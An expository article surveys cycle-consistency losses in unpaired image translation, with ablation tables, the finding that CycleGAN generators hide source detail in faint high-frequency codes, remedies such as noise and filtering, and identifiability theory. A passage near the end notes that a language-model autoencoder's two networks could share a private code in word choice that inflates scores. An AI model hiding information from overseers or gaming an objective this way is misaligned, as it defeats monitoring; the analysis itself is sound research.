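Requiring a CT-to-MR translation to be invertible narrows the choice of translations, but one that consistently mismatched patients would also be invertible. Some recent papers still overstate what the cycle loss can do. *L0-Norm-Based CycleGAN for Unpaired Brain CT-to-MR Synthesis* (2026) notes that an adversarial loss cannot determine which MR scan belongs to which CT scan, then states that the cycle term "resolves this ambiguity" by making each translation approximately invertible.

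### Why CycleGAN usually finds a sensible pairing

If the objective accepts every invertible pairing, something else must explain why CycleGAN turns a particular horse into a zebra in the same pose. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (Wang and Lin, 2024) followed the training of a zebra-to-horse translator. By the third of 200 passes through the data, the generator returned its input nearly unchanged. By the tenth, it turned yellow grass green, because the horse photographs generally had greener grass. Colour changes are easy to reverse and make the output more realistic, so they lower both kinds of loss. Training then continues from a recoloured copy that keeps every object in its place.

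This suggests that much of CycleGAN's faithfulness comes from the networks' structure and the order in which they learn things. The method's failures also fit this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, which requires a change of shape, the generator barely changed the input. They suspected that their architecture was better suited to changing appearance than geometry.

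In one run, Wang and Lin found after six passes that both generators had learned to invert colours. The intermediate images looked unrealistic, but the cycle loss stayed low because the two inversions cancelled out. They argue that networks in this state are unlikely to leave it, since any change to one generator would raise the cycle loss.

A milder version appeared when Zhu and colleagues translated Monet's paintings into photographs. The generator often turned daytime paintings into photographs taken at sunset, a change that both losses accept. They added an identity loss, which gives each generator an image already in its target domain and penalises any change:

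$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}}=\mathbb{E}_y\|G(y)-y\|_1+\mathbb{E}_x\|F(x)-x\|_1$$

This preserved the colours of the paintings by favouring generators that change little. That preference is an assumption about the task and does not come from the unpaired collections.

### Ablations on Cityscapes

Zhu and colleagues measured what each term in CycleGAN's training objective contributes on the Cityscapes street scenes. The dataset includes true pairs of label maps and photographs, which they used to score CycleGAN but not to train it. The forward cycle goes from label map to photograph and back, and the backward cycle goes from photograph to label map and back. Class accuracy and class overlap are both averaged over the types of object.

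| Training loss | Labels to photo: pixel accuracy | Class accuracy | Class overlap | Photo to labels: pixel accuracy | Class accuracy | Class overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle alone | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| GAN alone | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GAN and forward cycle | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| GAN and backward cycle | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
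| CycleGAN | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| pix2pix, with true pairs | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

When generating photographs, the GAN without any cycle loss has nearly the same pixel accuracy as CycleGAN, 0.51 against 0.52, but its class accuracy is lower, 0.11 against 0.17. When generating label maps, the GAN alone collapsed completely, producing the same map for every photograph. A developer who watched only pixel accuracy could have missed this, because 53% of the pixels were still correct, only five points fewer than CycleGAN's. The similar layout of street scenes again inflates this figure, but the class accuracy was only half of CycleGAN's.

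The cycle loss alone did worst in most columns because it does not reward outputs for matching the target domain. Two generators that copy their input have a cycle loss of zero, just as a text translator can pass a round-trip test by copying the sentence.

With only the forward cycle, the scores for photographs were slightly above those of the full system, but the label maps again collapsed to a single map. This is probably because the forward cycle trains the photo-to-label network only on generated photographs, so it does not constrain the network's output on real ones. With only the backward cycle, the system produced images that did not resemble label maps. Zhu and colleagues report that using either cycle alone often made training unstable.

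Even the full system closes only part of the gap to pix2pix, which reached 0.85 on label maps. However, CycleGAN's images can look as convincing as pix2pix's without being the right translation. In a test with maps and aerial photographs at 512 × 512 pixels, people mistook CycleGAN's aerial photographs for real ones in 37.5% of trials, against 33.9% for pix2pix.

### Roof details hidden in a grey patch

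Zhu and colleagues noticed that CycleGAN recovered its inputs well even when one domain held far more detail than the other. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler investigated how this was possible. They trained a CycleGAN for 500 passes over about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it aerial photographs that were not in the training set.

In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the area as solid grey, as a map should, but the photograph that $F$ reconstructed from that map had every dot in the right place. The same thing happened with nearly every aerial photograph, and with models trained on other datasets.

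The dots had to be in the map somehow. When the researchers applied adaptive histogram equalisation, a technique that exaggerates small differences between neighbouring pixels, the apparently blank regions of the generated map turned out to contain a fine pattern. They then added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V=\mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)+z)-F(G(x))\|_1$$

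Averaged over 50 photographs, $V$ came close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of about three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Nobody would notice such a change in the map. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which alters whole neighbourhoods of pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in a faint high-frequency signal rather than in the roads and buildings that a person would read.

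The code had a fairly regular structure. The researchers edited a tree into a grass field at one spot, then at another, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, $F$ produced a photograph with both trees. The same change did not reliably produce a tree when added to the map of a different place, and it sometimes caused visible flaws.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler connect this to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input very slightly to make a network produce a chosen output. They picked a target photograph $x^*$ and an unrelated map, and adjusted the map by gradient descent to minimise

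$$\|F(y)-x^*\|$$

A change too small to see was enough to make $F$ produce the target from virtually any starting map. The cycle loss $\|F(G(x))-x\|$ has the same form, with $G$ supplying the altered map, so training amounts to a continual attack on $F$ by $G$. In an ordinary attack, the target network is fixed or trained to resist, but the cycle loss trains $F$ to respond more strongly. The alteration needed to produce a target photograph shrank as training went on, which is evidence that both networks adapted to the code. This sensitivity is also a security problem, since an outsider could use it to make $F$ produce an image of their choice.

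*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes the result as collusion between networks. The result is its example of a system exploiting an objective outside reinforcement learning.

### Why a lossy translation leads to hiding

Many different aerial photographs have the same correct map, because a map leaves out the colour of roofs and the position of trees. If $G$ gives all of them that one map, the triangle inequality above guarantees a positive cycle loss. If $G$ instead gives each photograph a slightly different version of the map, $F$ can learn to tell the versions apart and the loss can fall towards zero. A 256 × 256 colour image has plenty of room for these differences, since raising or not raising each of its 196,608 values by one brightness level gives $2^{196{,}608}$ distinct images, enough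 to encode about 24 kilobytes of data.

The adversarial loss ought to oppose such a signal, and with a perfect discriminator it would. A $G$ that never gives two photographs the same output preserves all their variety, so the entropy of its outputs equals the entropy of the photographs:

$$H(G(X))=H(X)$$

If photographs are more varied than maps, then $H(X)>H(Y)$, and outputs from which every photograph can be recovered cannot have the distribution of real maps, so no generator can bring both losses to their minimum. In practice the discriminator has limited ability. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, point out that it never receives a real and a generated image with the same content, which makes a faint signal hard to detect. Hiding information in the output therefore raises the adversarial loss only slightly and lowers the cycle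 loss a lot. A faithful translation that hides nothing has a higher total loss, so the objective itself is flawed for this kind of task.

Once $F$ can reconstruct the input from the hidden code, the cycle loss does little to keep the visible translation correct. In an example from Bashkirova and colleagues, CycleGAN labelled part of a car as building and part as tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly from this wrong label map. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks marking the positions of cell nuclei into microscope images. In a severe case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, but CycleGAN still recovered the whole mask almost perfectly from it.

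A model can hide information in its output even when the translation doesn't have to lose any. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another, using the same set of actions, background, lighting and camera position in both collections. Each frame had one correct counterpart, but the reconstruction was still highly sensitive to faint noise in the translated frame. When a translation loses a lot of information, hiding it helps the optimal solution meet the training objective. Apparently, hiding can also be easier to learn than a faithful translation when no such loss is necessary.

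### Disrupting the hidden signal

The fragility that exposed the code suggests a way to prevent it. Bashkirova and colleagues added Gaussian noise $\Delta$ to the translation during training, before the second generator received it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}=\|F(G(x)+\Delta)-x\|_1$$

The noise now destroys a code of similar strength, so relying on such a code gives a high loss. The second remedy is a guess loss. An extra discriminator receives the input and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the reconstruction, while the generators are trained to make it fail. This gives a discriminator a real and a generated image of the same scene for the first time.

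One test for hidden information is to replace every colour in the generated label map with the nearest colour that real label maps use, which erases any faint signal. If the reconstruction error then rises sharply, the signal was carrying information. A second test measures how sensitive the reconstruction is to added noise. The table shows results for models that had to turn frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V into label maps.

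| System | Class accuracy | Rise in error after erasing the signal | Sensitivity to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.226 | 27.4 | 447 |
| With noise | 0.240 | 9.2 | 94 |
| With guess loss | 0.237 | 11.4 | 213 |
| pix2pix, with true pairs | 0.404 | – | – |

Both remedies removed much of the hidden information, but the translation improved only slightly and remained far worse than the paired system's. On aerial photographs and maps, the rise in error shrank from 21.8 to 12.3 with noise and to 7.5 with the guess loss, while class accuracy rose from 0.233 to 0.242 with noise and to 0.241 with the guess loss. The translation improved more on the actors, where its squared error fell from 32.5 to 22.2 with noise and to 23.6 with the guess loss.

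A model's output can also contain little hidden information and still be a bad translation. Bashkirova and colleagues added a cycle loss to MUNIT, another unpaired translator. The resulting model had the smallest rise in error on the game frames, 2.5, but a class accuracy of only 0.126.

Both remedies have drawbacks. The noise must be strong enough to destroy the code, and Bashkirova and colleagues set its level by looking for the lowest value at which details such as road texture disappeared from the reconstruction. The guess loss requires another network and still let some information through, including road markings. On the game frames, the researchers also lowered the cycle-loss weights for both remedies, which complicates the comparison with plain CycleGAN, although lowering the weights in plain CycleGAN made its translations unreliable. On the maps, the version with noise kept the original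 weights, so its gain is easier to attribute to the noise.

Utz and colleagues removed the high frequencies directly. Before computing the cycle loss, their method uses the discrete cosine transform to express the image as a sum of patterns from coarse to fine, sets the finest half to zero, and converts the result back to an image. The discriminators still receive the unfiltered image, so the generators are still trained to produce realistic texture.

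They tested the method by using it to train a nucleus detector. CycleGAN generated microscope images from random ellipses, and the detector trained on these images, with the reconstructed masks as labels. It then had to find nuclei in real images. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, recall is the share of real nuclei found, and F1 combines the two. A detection counted as correct if it overlapped the true nucleus by at least 50% in the first three columns, and by at least 75% in the last. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

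| Training of the image generator | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CycleGAN | 74.3 | 63.7 | 68.6 | 43.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 87.0 | 39.8 | 50.3 | 44.5 |
| Denoising network | 92.3 | 62.8 | 74.7 | 62.4 |
| High frequencies removed | 94.0 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 67.4 |

The rise in precision would be expected if hiding had caused the errors. The original CycleGAN's reconstructed masks marked nuclei that were invisible in the image, so the detector learned to find nuclei where there were none. Recall did not improve. Noise was the least reliable remedy. Its F1 score had a standard deviation of 37 points, probably because it made the adversarial training less stable. The denoising network removed only part of the hidden signal, and it needs more computation than a filter. On a second, more uniform collection of nuclei, the original CycleGAN hid less information,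 and filtering raised F1 only from 92.1 to 94.1 at the looser threshold.

Filtering did not make the translation faithful. The generated images still differed from the masks given to the generator, and nuclei could still be missing. However, the reconstruction now matched the generated image instead of the original mask. That was enough for Utz and colleagues because they could use the reconstructed mask as the label, but it would not work for someone who needs a correct image for a given mask. The filter also removes real fine detail, such as bright spots inside nuclei, from the images that the cycle loss receives.

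### When corruption fails

Gao, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing*, found the same problem in networks that edit a photograph of a face, for example by adding glasses. One network $G$ receives the image and the requested change $\Delta$, and the cycle loss requires that undoing the change restores the original:

$$x=G(G(x,\Delta),-\Delta)$$

StarGAN, a widely used face editor, lost wrinkles and moles when it added glasses to a face. When Gao and colleagues used it to remove the glasses again, nearly all of these details came back. When they tried a different edit on the output instead, the network tended to return the original face without making that edit. They also ran the network with no change specified, so the correct output was the original photograph. Hair and wrinkles still differed in the first output, but a second pass restored them almost perfectly.

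Requiring $G(x,0)=x$, the obvious remedy, leaves nothing to hide when there is no edit. According to Gao and colleagues, it also made the network return faces unchanged even when it should have edited them. They also tried blurring, flipping and rotating the edited image during training, but the generator still satisfied the cycle loss without visibly producing the details.

Low-pass filtering helped with nuclei, but blur may have failed with faces because the cycle loss requires the network to recover more detail. A mask contains only the positions of nuclei, which a visible image can show without any fine signal, while a face contains wrinkles and hair that the network must recover exactly. Blur corrupts one way of encoding that detail, but the loss still requires the network to recover it.

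Gao and colleagues reduced the need for a code instead. Their system uses a wavelet transform to separate fine detail from overall appearance, and passes the fine detail directly from the generator's early layers to its late ones. A second discriminator judges only the high frequencies, so it classifies an output without wrinkles as fake. They report better edits than those of earlier systems. The method suits tasks in which most of the source should reappear in the output, unlike map generation, where the texture of the roof should not appear at all.

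Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler proposed adding a fourth channel to the map image, beside red, green and blue, where the network could store whatever the map leaves out. The network would then hide less information in the visible channels, but it would still have to store that information somewhere as long as the loss requires recovering it.

### Asking for less than the exact input

The remaining option is to relax the cycle loss. Wang and Lin compared the original and the reconstruction partly through the discriminator's internal features, which describe an image more coarsely than its pixels do. A reconstructed zebra should count as correct if its stripes are plausible, even if they differ from the original ones. Wang and Lin gave the features more weight as training progressed. They also gradually lowered the weight of the whole cycle loss, because it helped early in training but became an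 obstacle later.

Their outputs generally looked more realistic, though the evidence is hand-picked examples from the training images. In some cases the generator painted zebra stripes around the horse, which the stricter loss would have discouraged. The results were also very sensitive to the settings. A third change, which weighted the cycle loss by the discriminator's score for the translated image, contributed little because that score stayed near 0.3 throughout training.

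Zhao, Wu and Dong (2020), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Adversarial Consistency Loss*, gave up pixel recovery altogether. Exact recovery works against removing glasses from a face, since the translated face has to retain some trace of the frames. Their system has a generator $G_T$ for the target domain and a generator $G_S$ for the source domain, both of which also receive random noise. From a source image $x$ it makes three others:

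$$\bar{x}=G_T(x,z_1),\qquad \hat{x}=G_S(\bar{x},z_2),\qquad \tilde{x}=G_S(x,z_3)$$

The translation is $\bar{x}$, a face without glasses. Translating it back gives $\hat{x}$, and $\tilde{x}$ is a variation on the original that never left the source domain. A consistency discriminator $\hat{D}$ receives the original together with one of the other two and tries to tell which it is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{acl}}=\mathbb{E}[\log\hat{D}(x,\hat{x})]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-\hat{D}(x,\tilde{x}))]$$

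The generators train to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, so the recovered face may wear different glasses, as long as it resembles the original as closely as the variations do. The noise is essential because without it each image would have only one variation, an identity loss would keep that variation close to $x$, and the requirement would be almost the same as exact recovery.

Zhao and colleagues report the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better.

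| System | Glasses removal | Male to female | Selfie to anime |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 48.71 | 21.30 | 102.92 |
| MUNIT | 28.58 | 19.02 | 101.30 |
| CouncilGAN | 27.77 | 18.10 | 98.87 |
| Adversarial consistency | 23.72 | 16.63 | 93.58 |

The comparison with CycleGAN overstates the effect of the consistency loss because the networks also differ. MUNIT and CouncilGAN use the same architecture as the new system, and the gaps to them are smaller. Like the new system, CouncilGAN has no cycle loss; it makes several generators agree with one another. Removing the consistency loss from the full system raised the distance on the male-to-female task from 16.63 to 23.96, more than removing any other component did.

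These distances compare sets of images, so they would not detect a wrong pairing or a hidden signal. The evidence that the translation keeps the right features comes from looking at the images, where skin colour, wrinkles and teeth tended to change without the consistency loss. Like the pixel loss, a discriminator that compares originals with round trips could in principle accept features recovered from a hidden code, although the code would need to carry far less information than the pixel loss requires.

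Zhao and colleagues' system has 54.9 million parameters, compared with CycleGAN's 28.3 million. Its loss on the size of the edited region needs different limits for each task. Training it to translate in both directions at once made the results worse, and it handled complex backgrounds poorly, as when turning horses into zebras. When it turned men into women, it sometimes erased part of their glasses, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the data. Data imbalance also caused the erased tumours in brain scans, and a looser consistency loss gives less protection against it.

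### Round trips in newer systems

The cycle loss is still used with newer architectures, such as the diffusion models in *CycleDiff* (2025). *CycleDiff* describes the cycle loss as insufficient for texture and structure, and adds a perceptual loss, which compares images through the features of a pretrained network. As defined in the paper, however, the perceptual loss also compares the source with the result of the round trip. Since neither loss compares the source with the translation itself, a hidden code could satisfy both.

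Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* applies a round trip to a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. One network turns an activation into a written description, a second reconstructs the activation from the description alone, and training rewards both for a close match. The choice and order of words could hide a code, much as faint pixel values can in an image, and the score does not depend on whether the description is true. Anthropic reports that the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved. That finding needs evidence beyond the reconstruction score, because a private code shared by the two networks would also raise the score.

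## Which other constraints tie an output to its source?

A round trip compares the source with its reconstruction, so the translation in between can be wrong or carry a hidden code. Other losses compare the source with the translation itself, or check whether images that resemble each other still do after translation. Most need only one generator because they do not translate the output back.

### Leaving target images unchanged

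CycleGAN's identity loss penalises any change to an image already in the target domain, which rules out a generator that tints or inverts every image. The loss does not directly constrain what happens to source images. If a generator that translates photographs into maps can distinguish the two, it can return every map unchanged and still translate each photograph into the wrong map.

In *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020) tested a stricter version on brain scans. Their formula penalises the difference between each source image and its own translation. They trained CycleGANs to translate between T1 and Flair scans, then flipped the outputs left to right and recomputed the loss. A brain is nearly symmetrical, so a flipped scan looks realistic but is the wrong translation. The table shows translation from T1 to Flair. Accuracy is the peak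 signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which rises as the output gets closer to the true scan.

| Weight of identity loss | Loss | Loss when flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the identity loss, flipping the scans reduced accuracy by more than eight decibels but barely raised the training objective. Adding the identity loss made the objective clearly lower for unflipped scans, although it improved the translations by less than one decibel. The identity loss also needs a small weight when the two domains look very different, because a correct translation must then change the image a lot.

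### Preserving distances between images

Benaim and Wolf (2017), in *One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping*, proposed DistanceGAN, which requires two images that are far apart in the source domain to stay far apart after translation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|_1-\mu_X}{\sigma_X}-\frac{\|G(x_i)-G(x_j)\|_1-\mu_Y}{\sigma_Y}\right|$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances within each training collection, so only relative distances matter. The loss penalises a constant generator, whose outputs are all at distance zero from one another, and it penalises most wrong pairings when the images are unevenly spaced. It does not penalise the swapped shoe and handbag of the earlier example, because two images have only one distance between them. It also does not penalise any transformation that preserves all distances, such as flipping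 every output or inverting its colours.

The correct translation may not preserve distances exactly. For true pairs of street photographs and label maps in Cityscapes, Benaim and Wolf measured a correlation of 0.65 between the distances in the two domains. The correct translation therefore has a positive loss, and another translation could in principle have a lower one.

One test of DistanceGAN against DiscoGAN, a cycle-consistent system much like CycleGAN, was to translate images of cars into images of other cars, where a good translation keeps the viewing angle. The normalised angle error was 0.306 for DiscoGAN, 0.135 for DistanceGAN and 0.098 for the two losses together. When the targets were human heads, the error was 0.137 for DiscoGAN and 0.097 for DistanceGAN, but the combination did worst, at 0.273.

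In the test with heads, DiscoGAN produced mirror images, and the combined system turned the heads by 90 degrees. Benaim and Wolf regarded both as legitimate ambiguities and subtracted the average error before scoring. Their scores therefore measure whether the angle changes consistently, which is not enough for a user who needs the correct angle.

### Rotating the image before translating it

Fu, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Geometry-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for One-Sided Unsupervised Domain Mapping*, used the fact that a street scene keeps its content when someone rotates the picture. Let $f$ be a 90-degree rotation or a vertical flip, and let $\tilde G$ translate the transformed images. Their system, GcGAN, minimises

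$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=\mathbb{E}_x\|G(x)-f^{-1}(\tilde G(f(x)))\|_1+\mathbb{E}_x\|\tilde G(f(x))-f(G(x))\|_1$$

The loss penalises errors that depend on the picture's orientation, but not consistent changes of colours or labels, such as marking trees as buildings.

With networks of unlimited capacity, the loss would not rule out any wrong map. For any such map $G$, the second translator can turn its input upright, apply $G$ and rotate the result back, which brings the loss to zero. A single network that recognises rotated pictures can do the same. The benefit must therefore come from how real networks learn. Fu and colleagues argue that the two translations are unlikely to fail in the same place, so each corrects the other.

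The Cityscapes experiments turned photographs into label maps. Class accuracy, averaged over three runs, rose from 0.160 with only the adversarial and identity losses to 0.234 when the rotation constraint was added, slightly above the 0.22 that Zhu and colleagues had reported for CycleGAN. Adding the cycle loss as well raised it to 0.246. Using separate networks for upright and rotated images made almost no difference.

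A harder test was to turn photographs of house numbers into handwritten digits and check whether a classifier still recognised the original number. GcGAN reached 32.5% with rotation and 33.3% with flipping, compared with 26.8% for DistanceGAN and 26.1% for CycleGAN. All of these are better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing, but each method still produced the wrong digit most of the time.

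### Tracing each patch to its place in the source

Park, Efros and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation*, compared small patches. Their method is called CUT. Take a patch of the generated zebra's forehead. An encoder, built from the first half of the generator, turns it into a list of numbers $v$. It does the same for the patch at the same place in the horse photograph, giving $v^+$, and for other patches of that photograph, giving $v_1^-,\dots,v_N^-$. The loss is

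$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot v^+/\tau)}{\exp(v\cdot v^+/\tau)+\sum_n\exp(v\cdot v_n^-/\tau)}$$

with $\tau=0.07$. It is low when the generated forehead resembles the horse's forehead more than it resembles the horse's legs or the grass. This discourages outputs that move objects around or replace the scene with another one. A consistent swap of categories can pass, because the encoder trains together with the generator and can learn to match trees in one domain with buildings in the other.

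Park and colleagues also applied the patch loss to target images, as a learned form of identity loss. FastCUT omits this term and gives the remaining patch loss a larger weight. The table gives their results for turning Cityscapes label maps into photographs, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) for turning horses into zebras.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Class accuracy | Distance, horse to zebra |
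|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 55.9% | 25.4% | 77.2 |
| Shared latent space | 56.5% | 22.5% | 133.8 |
| DistanceGAN | 42.2% | 12.6% | 72.0 |
| GcGAN | 63.2% | 26.6% | 86.7 |
| FastCUT | 59.9% | 24.3% | 73.4 |
| CUT | 68.8% | 30.7% | 45.5 |

CUT did best throughout. FastCUT scored slightly below CycleGAN in class accuracy, so CUT's advantage over CycleGAN on that measure depends on its full configuration. Without the identity term, training on Cityscapes sometimes collapsed, although it could recover. The ranking of the older methods is less certain. Benaim and Wolf found DistanceGAN slightly better than CycleGAN on the same task, with class accuracies of 0.19 and 0.17, but in this comparison DistanceGAN's class accuracy was half of CycleGAN's.

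Taking the comparison patches from other photographs made the results worse and produced repeated textures. CUT also put the stripes on the background when a horse stood in an unfamiliar pose, and in another image it added a tongue that was not in the source.

### Sharing a latent space or weights

Two domains can also share an internal representation, called a latent space. An encoder $E_X$ turns a source image into a code, and a decoder $D_Y$ turns the code into a target image. A second encoder and decoder, $E_Y$ and $D_X$, serve the other domain. The system translates with $D_Y(E_X(x))$ and trains on the requirements

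$$D_X(E_X(x))=x,\qquad D_Y(E_Y(y))=y$$

together with a loss that makes the codes from the two domains statistically alike. The reconstruction requirement excludes an encoder that discards its input. As with the cycle loss, a wrong pairing can still pass. If $E_X$ rearranges the codes without changing their distribution and $D_X$ reverses the rearrangement, every reconstruction stays the same but the translations change.

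Sharing weights makes such a rearrangement harder to learn. Liu and Tuzel's CoGAN uses two generators that share many layers, so they must build images in both domains from the same high-level features. This works best when the domains are closely related. In the Cityscapes results that Fu and colleagues list, CoGAN reached a class accuracy of 0.11 on label maps, half of CycleGAN's.

### Architecture as a constraint

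None of these losses alone determines the right pairing, but trained systems often find it, partly because image networks produce some maps much more easily than others. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so each output pixel depends mostly on nearby input pixels. Skip connections pass early features directly to late layers at the same position. A network with both can easily recolour a horse, but to mirror the picture it would have to move information from one side to the other.

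To measure how simple a learned map can be, Benaim and Wolf used a fixed matrix to approximate a CycleGAN that turned handbags into shoes. The matrix computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of input pixels. It roughly reproduced the shoes, and 99.5% of its entries were below 0.01. Much of the translation therefore amounted to moving pixels from fixed positions in the handbag image to fixed positions in the shoe image.

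Moriakov and colleagues removed most of these constraints when they trained a CycleGAN to translate MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to itself. The obvious solution was to return each digit unchanged. Their generator had a fully connected layer in the middle, which mixes information from all positions, and no skip connections across it. It learned to swap digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. In the brain-scan experiment, the generators had skip connections and did not flip the scans, even without the identity loss. The loss permitted both the digit swap and the flip, but the datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

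### Is the simplest map the intended one?

In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) proposed a general explanation. They suggested that the least complex map whose outputs match the target distribution tends to be the intended one. They define a map's complexity as the smallest number of layers a network needs to compute it.

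In their example, the source is a line segment of points $(x, 0.5)$ and the target a parallel segment of points $(x, 2)$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. Infinitely many maps carry one segment onto the other, since one can cut the first into pieces and reorder them. A network with a single layer of two units can produce only two:

$$(x,0.5)\mapsto(x,2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(x,0.5)\mapsto(1-x,2)$$

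Limiting the network removes every reordering except the mirror image, which is as simple as the intended map.

Galanti and colleagues tested the hypothesis by varying the number of layers in DiscoGAN on photographs of faces. They measured discrepancy, or how easily a discriminator can distinguish the outputs from real targets, and used a face-recognition network to measure the similarity between each face and its translation.

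| Layers | Men to women: discrepancy | Similarity | Removing glasses: discrepancy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.125 |

The four-layer networks had the highest similarity partly because they often failed to produce the target class. The best evidence comes from removing glasses, where going from eight to ten layers cut the similarity from 0.347 to 0.114 but left the discrepancy almost unchanged. The ten-layer network matched the target collection about as well, but with faces that no longer resembled the originals. The added depth may also have made it harder to pass on facial detail, so the test does not prove that complexity alone caused the drop.

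The hypothesis also implies that a small enough network needs no cycle loss. With the adversarial loss alone, translated faces stayed close to their sources, as did shoes generated from drawn edges, but handbags turned into unrelated shoes.

Another prediction was that real image collections have few simple symmetries. Galanti and colleagues tested this by training networks to map a collection to itself and rewarding them for changing the images. The smaller networks returned their inputs anyway, some larger ones changed only the background colour, and the remaining maps did not recover the original images after a round trip. The network that exchanged digits is a counterexample, since it found a symmetry without any reward for doing so. Digits may be especially vulnerable because they form ten separate groups of similar size, so exchanging two groups hardly changes the overall distribution.

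Galanti and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that first trains a small network $g$ to find the pairing, then a larger network $h$ to match the target distribution while staying close to $g$. The larger network produced sharper images and kept the alignment best when it had eight layers, only two more than the small one.

### When unpaired data have only one answer

The rearrangements that let wrong pairings pass the cycle loss are called symmetries of the collection. Moriakov and colleagues proved that they account for every alternative solution. If $G$ and $F$ are a perfect pair, any other perfect pair has the form $G\circ\varphi$ and $\varphi^{-1}\circ F$, where $\varphi$ is a symmetry of the source images. CycleGAN therefore has exactly as many perfect solutions as the source collection has symmetries, so the solution is unique only if the sole symmetry leaves every image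 in place.

Real images almost never meet that condition, because any distribution with a continuous part, such as gradual variation in lighting or size, has infinitely many symmetries. Many of these are too irregular for a network to learn. But if an invertible network can generate the images from Gaussian noise, every rotation of the noise gives a smooth symmetry of the image distribution.

The identity loss does not settle the matter. With $\alpha$ as its weight and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}$ as the full loss including it, Moriakov and colleagues proved

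$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G\circ\varphi,\varphi^{-1}\circ F)\le\max(C,1)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ext}}(G,F)+2\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\|\varphi(x)-x\|$$

where $C$ limits how much $\varphi^{-1}$ can stretch distances. If a symmetry moves each image only slightly and stretches little, the wrong solution costs almost no more than the right one. They advise against using CycleGAN between very different domains in critical tasks such as medical imaging.

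A small example shows which maps each constraint rules out. Suppose a single number describes each image, the four source images are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the correct translation adds 10. The targets are 8, 9, 11 and 12, all equally common. Because the source values are symmetric about zero, the mirrored map $10-x$ produces the same set of targets.

| Requirements | Maps that remain |
|---|---|
| Match the target distribution | 24 |
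| Match it, with a perfect round trip | 24 |
| Match it and preserve all distances | 2 |
| Match it separately within two labelled groups | 4 |
| Match within the groups and preserve all distances | 1 |

Only the correct map and its mirror image preserve distances. The groups in the last two rows are {−2, 1} and {−1, 2}, whose correct targets are {8, 11} and {9, 12}. The mirrored map sends −2 to 12, which is in the wrong group, so the labels rule it out. The labels help only if they break the symmetry. With the groups {−2, 2} and {−1, 1}, the mirrored map would send every point to the correct group, and the labels would not rule it out.

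Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, describe the general form of this remedy, which Shrestha and Fu introduced in 2024. Each image in both domains carries a label $u$, such as an attribute, and the translator $g$ has to match the distributions separately for every value of the label:

$$p\big(g(x)\mid u=u_i\big)=p\big(y\mid u=u_i\big)\qquad\text{for every } i$$

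A wrong map now has to come from a symmetry shared by all these distributions, which becomes less likely as the labels become more varied, but every image needs a label.

Shrestha and colleagues replace the labels with a single true pair and the assumption that each part of the translation's input affects only a few parts of its output, in a pattern that distinguishes the inputs. Among the maps that match the distributions, they look for the one with the fewest such dependencies. They first prove that this leaves only maps that reorder the input coordinates or change each one separately. Matching the distributions then reduces these to a finite number, and a randomly chosen true pair rules out all the wrong ones with probability one.

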